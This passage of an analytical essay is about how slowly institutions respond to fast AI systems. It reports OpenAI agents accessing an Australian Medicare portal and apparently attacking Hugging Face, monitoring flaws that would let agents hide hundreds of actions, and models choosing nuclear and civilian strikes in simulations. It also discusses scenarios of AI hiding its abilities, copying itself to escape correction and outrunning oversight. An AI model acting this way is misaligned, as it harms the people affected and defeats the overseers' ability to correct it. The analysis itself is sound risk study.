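OpenAI published its account on 25 September and announced a wider pause, covering all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It said it had decided on the wider pause after stopping the original run, but didn't say when. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause*. That count starts on 20 September, so OpenAI seems to have counted from the day of the incident. The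 wider pause lasted at least six days and may have lasted less than 11.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A regulator or rival that relied on OpenAI's announcements would have believed for those three weeks that training was still on hold.

Both pauses began with an alert, so neither is evidence about events that OpenAI's monitoring misses. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a trial review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this. The September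 incident may also have included other activity. Kahn reports that Transluce, an AI research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 US time (19 June in eastern Australia), another OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data while researching medical spending. The data was in an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

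On 23 November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them by day and often by minute, so readers can follow the loop across two institutions. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, depended on OpenAI for the "observe" step of its loop.

| Stage | Ends when | Time taken |
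|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the access in its records | OpenAI has documented it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells the agency | An email arrives, 10 September, 2.42 am | At least 29 days |
| The agency notices the email | Staff read it, 11 September, 2.12 pm | 35 hours 30 minutes |
| The agency verifies the problem, decides and acts | The portal goes offline, 15 September, 6 pm | 4 days 4 hours |

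The loop took about 88 and a half days from the access to the first effect of the response. Services Australia accounted for less than six of those days, so the loop would still have lasted 83 days if its staff had closed the portal the moment the email arrived.

OpenAI discovered the access only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to search its old records, which included billions of runs. The search is slow. Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that, in October, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using some 7,000 specialised processors to examine about 50 petabytes of data. Without the search, the loop might never have closed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might not have discovered the access if OpenAI had not written.

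The 29 days between finding the access and reporting it are harder to defend. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first. Gathering evidence is a legitimate reason to wait before accusing someone or announcing a conclusion, but even a vague warning would have let the agency check its logs and take the portal offline. Kwon himself said "it is better to inform even with partial information." European Union data protection law already works on this principle. An organisation that learns of a personal data breach generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator and may supply missing details later.

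The email then waited a day and a half because OpenAI had sent it to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found it on a Friday afternoon during what the agency called a "daily sweep" of the inbox, although a sweep done every day should have caught it within about 24 hours. The documents place the first attempt to validate the report on Monday. Neither the wait in the inbox nor the delay over the weekend served any obvious purpose.

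Verification on Monday and Tuesday did serve a purpose, since anyone can send a false report to a public address and closing a government service inconveniences its users. But the agency may have needed less proof before acting. The portal held statistics and people could do without it for a few days, so staff could have taken it offline on suspicion and restored it if the warning proved false.

Much of the public criticism concerned a different interval, the nine days between OpenAI's email and the Prime Minister's office learning of it on 19 September. By then the portal had been offline for four days, so the delay didn't prolong the agent's access or the portal's exposure, but it did hold up the political response. Technical staff and politicians were orienting to different questions. Services Australia had rated the incident "low" in impact, which was a reasonable description of the technical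 damage but a poor guide to how ministers would react to a foreign company's AI model entering a government system.

The outer loops were slower. Parliament's AI committee questioned Kwon on 6 October, 109 days after the access (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, The Straits Times, 2026). The government is considering a duty to report incidents of this kind and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. If it does, the bill will come at least six months after the access and will still have to become law.

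The first date in the table is the least certain. OpenAI had documented the access "by" 12 August, so it may have known earlier and taken more than 29 days to report it. The documents come from the Australian side, so they don't show what OpenAI's staff were doing between 12 August and 10 September.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act, the best-known general law on AI, in April 2021. It could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, until 2 August 2026, five years and three months later.

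| Step | Date | Days since the step before | A leading OpenAI model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | – | GPT-3 |
| Negotiators for Parliament and the member states agree on the content | 9 December 2023 | 962 | GPT-4 |
| The Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 236 | GPT-4o |
| Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 366 | o3 |
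| The Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 365 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI's leading model was different at every step, and the table omits several that were released and replaced between steps. GPT-5 was released five days after the duties began. Anthropic and Google also had the best available model at times, so the best model changed more often than OpenAI's products alone show.

The 1,929 days from proposal to enforcement do not measure a full loop for general-purpose models, because the proposal was not a response to them. The Commission sorted AI systems by intended use and proposed banning a few uses and placing heavy duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants. A chatbot that can write poems, computer code or legal letters has no single intended use, and the 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for such models.

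EU lawmakers were already discussing general-purpose AI when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Its success made the subject urgent, and they argued over the rules until the final days of the talks in December 2023. Counting from ChatGPT's release, the first binding duties on general-purpose AI took two years and eight months, and the powers to enforce them took three years and eight months.

Some of that time improved the law. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft within a year, the AI Act would have had no specific rules for the models that soon mattered most. The long negotiation also helped build support among 27 governments and a directly elected parliament, which approved the final text by 523 votes to 46. The last two years in the table, 38% of the total, were a deliberate wait that gave companies time to prepare and the Commission time to recruit experts and write guidance.

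Because of that wait, developers spent a year with duties that the Commission could not enforce with fines. They may still have changed their behaviour, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice based on the Act in 2025, though Meta refused. The dates of the legislative steps are public, but nobody can say exactly how long the Act took to have its first effect, because there is no public record of when a company first tested or released a model differently because of it.

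### The pacing problem

Scholars of law and technology call the gap between technical change and the law's response the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert devoted a 2011 book to it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant attributes the gap to lawmakers often writing rules as if technology would stay the same, and to legislatures, regulators and courts becoming slower to adapt. If both causes are real, the gap can widen even when technology develops at a steady rate.

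Passing laws sooner may not help, for a reason David Collingridge gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it has become expensive. The Commission's 2021 draft illustrates the first half of this dilemma. It came early enough to influence companies' plans, but the Commission did not foresee which kind of AI would need rules most.

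Critics of the pacing problem reply that the law doesn't have to change each time the technology does. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, made a well-known version of this argument in a 1996 lecture on the law of cyberspace. He said that many court cases concern horses, including sales of horses and people kicked by them, but that a course on "the law of the horse" would teach students less than general courses on contracts and injuries. On this view, a company that carelessly lets its software damage someone else's computers can be liable under old rules, whichever model it was running.

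Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, took a position between the two in a 2007 article, *Recurring Dilemmas*. She distinguished several problems that a new technology can cause. It may do harm that no rule covers, or make it unclear how an existing rule applies. An old rule may also cover too much or too little, or no longer serve a purpose. A court can often clarify a rule without new legislation, but a harm that no rule covers may need a new statute. The number of models that appear while a law is in progress doesn't show which of these problems they cause, if any.

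The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models are mostly general, as critics recommend. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay." Neither duty is tied to a particular model or technique, so the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol did not make them outdated.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That figure could become outdated, for instance if developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The Commission can therefore change it without a new act, and Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object. This is a nested loop, in which a quicker process adjusts the number while the main rules, which take the slower process to change, stay in place.

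The reply is strongest against the complaint that a law that takes five years to make must be out of date when it arrives, but it has two weaknesses. First, a rule is general only in the ways its drafters thought of, and the 2021 draft covered many kinds of software but missed models with no fixed use. Second, even a rule that never changes has to be applied to each new model, so someone must gather evidence, hear the company's side and reach a finding.

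If a regulator needs six months to examine a model and the developer releases a new one every four, each finding concerns a model that has already been replaced. The finding can still be useful if the new model has the same fault, or if the regulator penalises a practice that the developer would otherwise have continued. But if each model brings new risks, the regulator needs to finish its examination faster or start it earlier. Rewriting the statute would allow this only if the new text gave the regulator access to models before their release.

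## The military argument for handing decisions to machines

A regulator that responds too slowly can usually try again with the next model. A warship that responds too slowly to a missile can't, and some military writers conclude that people should give up certain decisions in war. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI cuts the time needed to observe and orient almost to nothing.
2. If a person must still approve each action, that approval becomes the slowest stage of the loop.
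3. A rival may let its machines act without approval.
4. The side that keeps the approval will then lose.
5. It must therefore give up the approval, at least in operations where speed decides the outcome.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, follows these steps for "a specific class of decisions". Its author starts with cyber defence, treats lethal force as a harder case, and would keep people in charge of most planning, intelligence analysis and logistics.

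The Pentagon has extended this reasoning to choosing targets in general. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine states that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon, fell out with it over this question. The company considers the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and wants people to make the final decision to use force.

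### Missile defence

The argument is strongest at sea. A missile flying 5 metres above the water comes into view of a radar 20 metres up when it is about 28 kilometres away. It then arrives in about a minute and a half at 300 metres a second, or half a minute at three times that speed. The Phalanx, a gun that ships carry as a last defence, fires when the missile is within roughly 2 kilometres, which leaves less than seven seconds at the lower speed. Nobody can usefully review a decision in that time, so since the 1980s navy crews have switched on the automatic mode beforehand.

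During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, a US air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both men aboard. The British inquiry found that the battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

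On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the military analyst Paul Scharre writes that the system had falsely detected a ballistic missile. A headquarters ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Even a very accurate classifier can mistake friendly aircraft for enemy missiles when the aircraft greatly outnumber the missiles. Suppose it recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. With 10 missiles and 20,000 friendly flights, it raises about 10 correct alarms and 2 false ones, so about one alarm in six is false.

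Defenders of delegation can reply that Patriot batteries also destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same war, by the US Army's count, and that a person approved the launch against the Tornado. People also make this kind of mistake without much help from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

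The Tornado case supports giving crews better identification data and training them to recognise false alarms as well as threats, but it gives little support to a rule that a person must fire the weapon.

### Cyber defence

The Cipher Brief supports its case with the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack. That average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's makers extrapolate that it will reach one minute by 2028. The bias from very recent flaws, described earlier, may exaggerate the fall.

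Even if the trend is right, removing the reviewer helps only if the time saved changes who finishes first. Suppose a company needs 10 hours to test a patch, 1 hour to approve it and 4 hours to install it. The patch is in place after 15 hours with the review and 14 without it, so removing the review helps only if the attack comes between hour 14 and hour 15. It makes no difference if attackers need 1 hour, because the company is too late either way, or if they need 24, because the patch is already installed.

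The reply is that AI can also automate the testing and installation. If those steps took a few minutes, the hour of review would make up nearly the whole loop. Cyber defenders can also reverse many of their actions, such as disconnecting a server for 10 minutes. If a machine does this wrongly, the company loses some business, so the case for delegation is much better than it is for an attack on someone else's network.

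### From one engagement to a campaign

In a 2021 essay for JAPCC, the defence analyst Owen Daniels doubts that the loop model applies at all above the level of a single engagement. He points out that a large operation involves many people, whose loops differ in length and depend on one another. Each added link is another place where bad information can enter, and pressure for speed makes the resulting errors worse. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* adds that strategy depends less on fast decisions than on identifying the right problem, which commanders, allies and staffs have to do together.

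Loop time can still be measured at these levels, but the human decision is often a small part of it. In the earlier example, the division that met enemy tanks on its flank took two hours to respond, and its commander used 10 minutes of that. Replacing him with a machine would save at most 8% of the response time, because the battalion would still have to drive to the road.

Defenders have two better arguments at this level. The first is that one person can't approve decisions fast enough for a large number of drones. A person who spends 30 seconds on each approval can handle 120 an hour, far too few for a thousand drones that each need a decision every few minutes. The second is that a drone can't request approval without a radio link. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves through the last part of an attack because jamming cuts the link to the operator. But the operator can still choose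 the target before the link fails, so jamming means the human decision has to come earlier and doesn't require removing it.

#### Data and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, rather than simply replacing human decisions. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a blip is a missile. Judgement determines what the outcomes are worth, such as how much risk to civilians a commander should accept to stop the missile. AI makes prediction easier, but predictions are of little use without good data and clear judgement.

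Their analysis gives four cases. The examples here are illustrative:

| Data | Judgement | Who should decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Clear | A machine can | A missile approaches a ship over empty sea |
| Good | Difficult | People, using the machine's predictions | A weapons factory stands beside a school |
| Poor | Clear | People, because automation is premature | Aircraft approach, but identification signals are unreliable |
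| Poor | Difficult | People | An exercise near the border may hide an invasion |

The Tornado fell into the third case. The crew had a clear goal, to stop missiles and spare friendly aircraft, but they had poor data. In other operations, judgement is scarcer than data. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack both, by corrupting data and creating situations that existing rules don't cover. They therefore expect wars with AI to involve more confusion and friction than the image of rapid robotic war suggests.

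A defender of handing decisions to machines can answer that commanders often settle difficult questions of judgement in advance, in their rules of engagement, and that the machine then applies those judgements without waiting for a person.

### What a rival might do

Whether a rival's weapon waits for approval may depend on a software setting that outsiders cannot see, so each side has a reason to plan for the worst. However, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised in some form to keep people in control of the gravest decision, the use of nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*).

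Suppose two navies each respond in 60 seconds with human approval and 5 seconds without it. If both remove the approval, neither gains an advantage in speed, and each has 55 fewer seconds to catch a mistake. Both would be safer if both kept it. Defenders of automation reply that neither navy can verify such an agreement, and that a navy that kept its promise while the other cheated might lose its ships. This is a serious reply where 55 seconds would decide the battle. Elsewhere, the side with slower units can win, as the Allied deception before Normandy showed.

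### White's "predict-act"

Sam White, of the US Army War College, thinks that delegation is already changing the loop itself. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, describes three stages:

- **Recognise, decide, act.** Software merges observation and orientation. The F-35 fighter combines data from its radar, cameras and radio links into one picture on the pilot's visor.
- **Anticipate, decide, act.** Software forecasts what the enemy may do. In Ukraine, groups of drones reassign their roles in anticipation of jamming.
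- **Predict, act.** Software makes a prediction and attaches a confidence score. If the score passes a preset level, the system acts without a further human decision.

In the last stage, the commander's decision moves to an earlier time. She chooses the conditions under which the machine will act, and above all the confidence it needs. White would require near-certainty in a murky crisis and accept less in a fast defensive battle. A simple calculation supports him. If *W* is the harm from attacking a harmless target and *M* is the harm from letting a real threat through, the machine should act only when the probability of a real threat exceeds

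*W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

The confidence required to attack is 99% if a wrong attack would be 99 times as harmful as a missed threat, and 20% if a missed threat would be four times as harmful as a wrong attack. This rule works only if the system's confidence scores are accurate. A system that reports 95% confidence may be right only 80% of the time in a war that differs from its training data.

White names three main risks. An enemy can deceive the system by feeding its sensors false signals to trigger the response he wants. Predictions based on past data can miss rare events, which a creative enemy may exploit. And two opposing systems can escalate against each other before anyone realizes a crisis has begun. He compares this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped to wipe roughly a trillion dollars off US share prices within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss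 the same day, but deaths in a missile exchange could not be reversed.

Escalation is dangerous partly because each exchange takes so little time. If each side answers 20% harder than the last blow it received, then after 20 exchanges the blows are 38 times as hard as the first. Leaders have almost three weeks to stop if there is one exchange a day, but only 100 seconds if there is one every five seconds.

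Defenders of automated decisions can reply that people also fall for deception and misjudge events without precedent, as the German command did in 1944. Designers can program a machine to respond to an attack with less force than it received, or not to respond at all. White himself proposes that systems default automatically to restraint, such as a "silent standby". He also proposes teams that try to fool their own side's systems, and random checks in which staff reconstruct a machine's reasoning by hand.

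White's account has two weaknesses. Most of the weapons he cites as already working this way, such as Aegis, Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, predict where an object will be in a few seconds. Physics limits the possible answers, and engineers can test the predictions in thousands of trials. Predicting that an enemy will attack tomorrow is a different task, and success with missiles is little evidence that a machine can do it. White also treats Boyd's loop as a simple circle. As one reader of the essay objected, software that assembles a picture improves observation, but the orientation that gives the picture meaning may be skipped without anyone noticing. Boyd's fuller diagram already had a path from orientation straight to action, but it kept the feedback that could correct a mistake.

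### Petrov and the value of time for doubt

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

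By Petrov's later account, the system had given the warning its highest reliability rating. A machine that acted on that rating alone would have passed the warning on as real. Petrov had time to doubt it because the missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and radar would have detected them well before then. Waiting is useful when new evidence can arrive before the decision has to be made. For this reason, the minute available in the Tornado case had some value, but the seven seconds available with a Phalanx have almost none.

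Petrov's case can't show that people are generally better than machines at such decisions. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted a report of five missiles. Nobody can know what a different officer would have done that night. Petrov became famous because he was right, though he later said he had been far from certain. Defenders of automation can add that a simple rule, such as requiring both satellites and radar to confirm an attack, would have produced the same restraint, but someone would have had to write that rule before the first false alarm.

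### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they make or recommend such decisions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally a random accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

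| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games. The main text attributes both to the accident rule, although some footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

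The results most relevant to speed come from the games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This suggests that a model's restraint in a slow crisis may not last when time is short. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The deadlines were also set in turns rather than seconds, and no people played the same games for comparison.

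A much larger test by Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and varied the country and wording. They asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22%.

The two studies count nuclear use differently, which explains part of the gap between their results. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 27% of games of average length. The rest of the gap may come from the way a crisis builds over many turns, or from differences in the options or the models.

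Inconsistency may matter more for a machine that acts without approval. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't necessarily mean caution. Jensen and colleagues likewise had no human answers for comparison.

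Conventional attacks raise similar concerns. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian targets, which violates the law of war. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians in later turns than in early ones. These models are now old, and Drinkall doesn't claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

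Defenders can fairly say that nobody proposes to put an unmodified chatbot in charge of nuclear weapons, and that missile interceptors don't use chatbots. The experiments are more relevant to software that recommends plans to commanders, who still make the decision but choose from a list that the model wrote.

### The roles people can keep

The Cipher Brief poses a dilemma: the machine saves little time if that human repeats its work, but her approval may mean nothing if she doesn't. For a list of 60 targets, spending 10 minutes on each takes 10 hours, while spending 20 seconds on each takes 20 minutes and could miss almost anything that isn't obvious.

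Checking can be quicker than repeating the work, though, if the reviewer looks for errors that the machine is likely to make. Some targeting experts suggest that software could compare each target with public maps and flag anomalies for a person, as NDTV reports. The reviewer could then spend her time on the five doubtful targets out of 60. People can also take part at other points:

| Role | What the person does | What it requires |
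|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action | Time and information to examine each case |
| On the loop | Watches and can stop the machine | Time to notice a mistake before it does harm |
| Before the loop | Sets the targets, area, duration and confidence level | Conditions that stay close to those expected |
| After the loop | Reviews results and changes the rules | A first mistake that the side can survive |

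A person on the loop may be unable to intervene in time. If a machine fires 5 seconds after it detects a target and its supervisor needs 15 seconds to understand the screen, she can prevent only the next shot. For a Phalanx, most human control has to come before the loop starts, when the captain decides where and when to switch it on. For a planned air strike hours away, speed is not a good reason to remove human approval.

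### Official policy

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and its use. Under the directive's 2023 version, supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from its special senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the policy needs an update because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

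In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but its new targeting doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop rather than in it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for working out the plan, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

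No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The countries agreed to spend two years developing an instrument that may or may not be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). They had already discussed the subject for more than 10 years. The forum works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block the result.

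## The argument that AI could act faster than people can correct it

People who want to hand military decisions to machines assume that the machines will do what their owners want. A separate argument concerns AI systems that do something people would want to stop. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems complete the relevant loops far faster than institutions.
2. In the contests that matter, the faster side can act before correction arrives.
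3. Institutions cannot speed up enough without giving decisions to AI.
4. Some AI systems will pursue aims that people would want to correct.
5. So people may lose the ability to correct them.

Here, correcting a system means stopping it, changing its behaviour or undoing what it has done. Premise 4 gives people a reason to correct some systems. Premises 1 and 2 imply that the correction will come too late, and premise 3 rules out the obvious remedy. The writers who inspired the argument mostly defended one or two of these premises, often through stories.

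A late correction can still work. OpenAI took more than eight days to respond to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but it could still shut the agents down. People lose the ability to correct a system only if it uses the delay to put itself beyond their reach, perhaps by copying itself to computers they don't know about. If the system needs time *E* to escape correction and the institution needs time *C* to correct it, both counted from when the system first misbehaves, the argument holds only when *E* is less than *C*. People can still correct a system that makes a million decisions a second if *E* is a year and *C* is a week.

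### Minds that run very fast

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "speed superintelligence" to mean a mind that can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage.

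Bostrom then imagines that the mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches a friend drop a teacup. The cup seems to take several hours to reach the carpet, long enough for the mind to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A fall from table height actually lasts about 0.4 seconds, which would feel like a little over an hour. But the mind can't catch the cup without a hand that moves fast enough, and thinking faster doesn't make the courier deliver the replacement any sooner.

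Bostrom recognised that the outside world would seem very slow to a mind that ran much faster than a human one. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on his chapter, he suggested that such a mind might partly cope by being tiny or virtual. He also described collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds, and quality superintelligence, which thinks better rather than faster. The notes point out that speed helps even when work can't be divided. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one.

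Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses a slow-motion film to illustrate how much faster than people AI systems could act. In about 12 years of explaining the risks of AI, he had found that people often asked for one story of how it could go wrong, thought of a way to prevent it, and stopped worrying. He now begins with the film, which shows people at a station, where almost nobody seems to move. He tells viewers that transistors work about 10 million times faster than brain cells, and asks them to imagine AI systems deciding and acting at that pace all over the world. One year for people would be 10 million years for the systems, and people would seem as still as plants or rocks.

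The film shows a much smaller difference in speed. One reader estimated from the frame rates that it runs about 26 times slower than life, which would mean the train really took 4.6 seconds to stop. At Critch's ratio, the same stop would seem to last almost a year and a half. Another reader objected that the film encourages people to picture AI as a fast human, when an AI might also understand the world very differently.

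In *That Alien Message*, a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, humans are the fast side. The stars begin to flicker in a code, at one bit a second. They stop after six weeks and about four million bits, and the next instalment comes ten years later. People work out that the instalments are frames of a film from a universe with different physics, and that their own universe is a simulation run by aliens who are slow and not very clever.

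The humans hide how much they have understood. Once the aliens show them how to reply, the humans study alien psychology, persuade the aliens to give them network access, and get one alien to mix the contents of some vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines. From the first conversation to the end, three days pass for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity, about 60 billion times as long.

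In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, the humans win partly through concealment, since the aliens never observe anything that would make them respond. The humans' speed also helps them little until the tiny machines exist, when the narrator remarks that they can finally act "at a reasonable speed". They thus face a physical bottleneck, which they overcome with a technology that nobody has yet built. Yudkowsky also made the humans cleverer than the aliens, so the story can't show what speed would achieve by itself. One commenter on an animated version called it a poor analogy for AI risk, but a semi-reasonable way to see why a vastly superhuman AI with the wrong aims would be dangerous.

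### Companies that outrun their regulators

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes another of Critch's scenarios, in which no single mind needs to be superfast. AI software that helps managers run companies works so well that companies with human managers fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other and replace most of their workers with software and robots.

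These companies soon find that waiting for human-run banks wastes time, so they switch to digital currencies. This removes the records that auditors rely on. The goods they sell are cheap, so a competition regulator that looks for harm to consumers finds none. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they already depend on the companies for basic needs.

In a second version, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand more detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. People ask their governments to shut the companies down, but governments can't do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The outcome is the same as in the first version. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one company or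 AI system may change little, because competition pushes others to take its place. He compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant when one member wanders off.

The fastest version of Critch's story takes about two years. Automated trading organisations appear in the first month and have deals with almost every major company by day 150. EU negotiators took more than six times as long, 962 days, to agree on the content of the AI Act. Later in the story, factories that build factories spread across the Earth, each producing five more a day. At that rate, one factory could become about 60 million in ten days if materials never ran short. This stage depends on construction being nearly as quick as computation. Critch takes no position on how fast such events could happen in reality.

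### Progress that outruns a warning

A fast mind or an automated economy would develop gradually, so people might see trouble coming. *Continuity Assumptions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains that if abilities grow continuously, developers will have an AI that is bad at deceiving people before they have one that is good at it. They can test for deception throughout training and slow down or stop if the scores rise.

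One commenter replied that the difference between a smooth rise and a sudden jump stops mattering in practice once the rise "gets inside your OODA loop". Another imagined an AI that went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours, and expected people to squander even two years of warning, but thought 30 years would be different. The post's author answered that developers control the training and can halt it if their oversight loop is fast enough. A third person objected that an AI might fake a plateau until it was much stronger.

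Whether gradual progress helps therefore depends on how much warning people get and how quickly they can act on it. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, and tests raise an alarm when it reaches a quarter of the dangerous level, which gives people eight months to respond. That is ample time for a company that can stop a training run in hours, but not enough for a legislature that needs 21 months. If the AI hides its ability until it reaches 90% of the dangerous level, people have only about 18 days.

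*Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's three categories for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff could take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one as little as minutes. Legislatures could respond during a slow takeoff but might be too slow for a moderate one. In a takeoff of minutes, even a company with good monitoring would probably respond too late.

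#### A loop of six months

An AI system might outpace a society without being fast in the ordinary sense. A language model usually learns nothing lasting while people use it, but its successor trains on newer text, including text that earlier models wrote or influenced. On this view, the series of models has an OODA loop. It observes through its training data and acts through its outputs, some of which people publish and the next model trains on.

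If the developer trains a new model every six months, this loop takes about six months. Societies took one or two years to reach settled views about COVID-19, and the AI Act took more than five years to become enforceable for general-purpose models. A six-month loop would be roughly two to ten times as fast as these responses.

It is uncertain whether a series of models is an agent. Developers choose the training data and adjust each model before release, so they make most of the decisions in this loop. The idea that the models could outmanoeuvre society remains speculative. To do so, each model would have to push public text in a consistent direction, and its successors would have to pick up the same tendency and keep it through training.

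### From a processing ratio to a loop ratio

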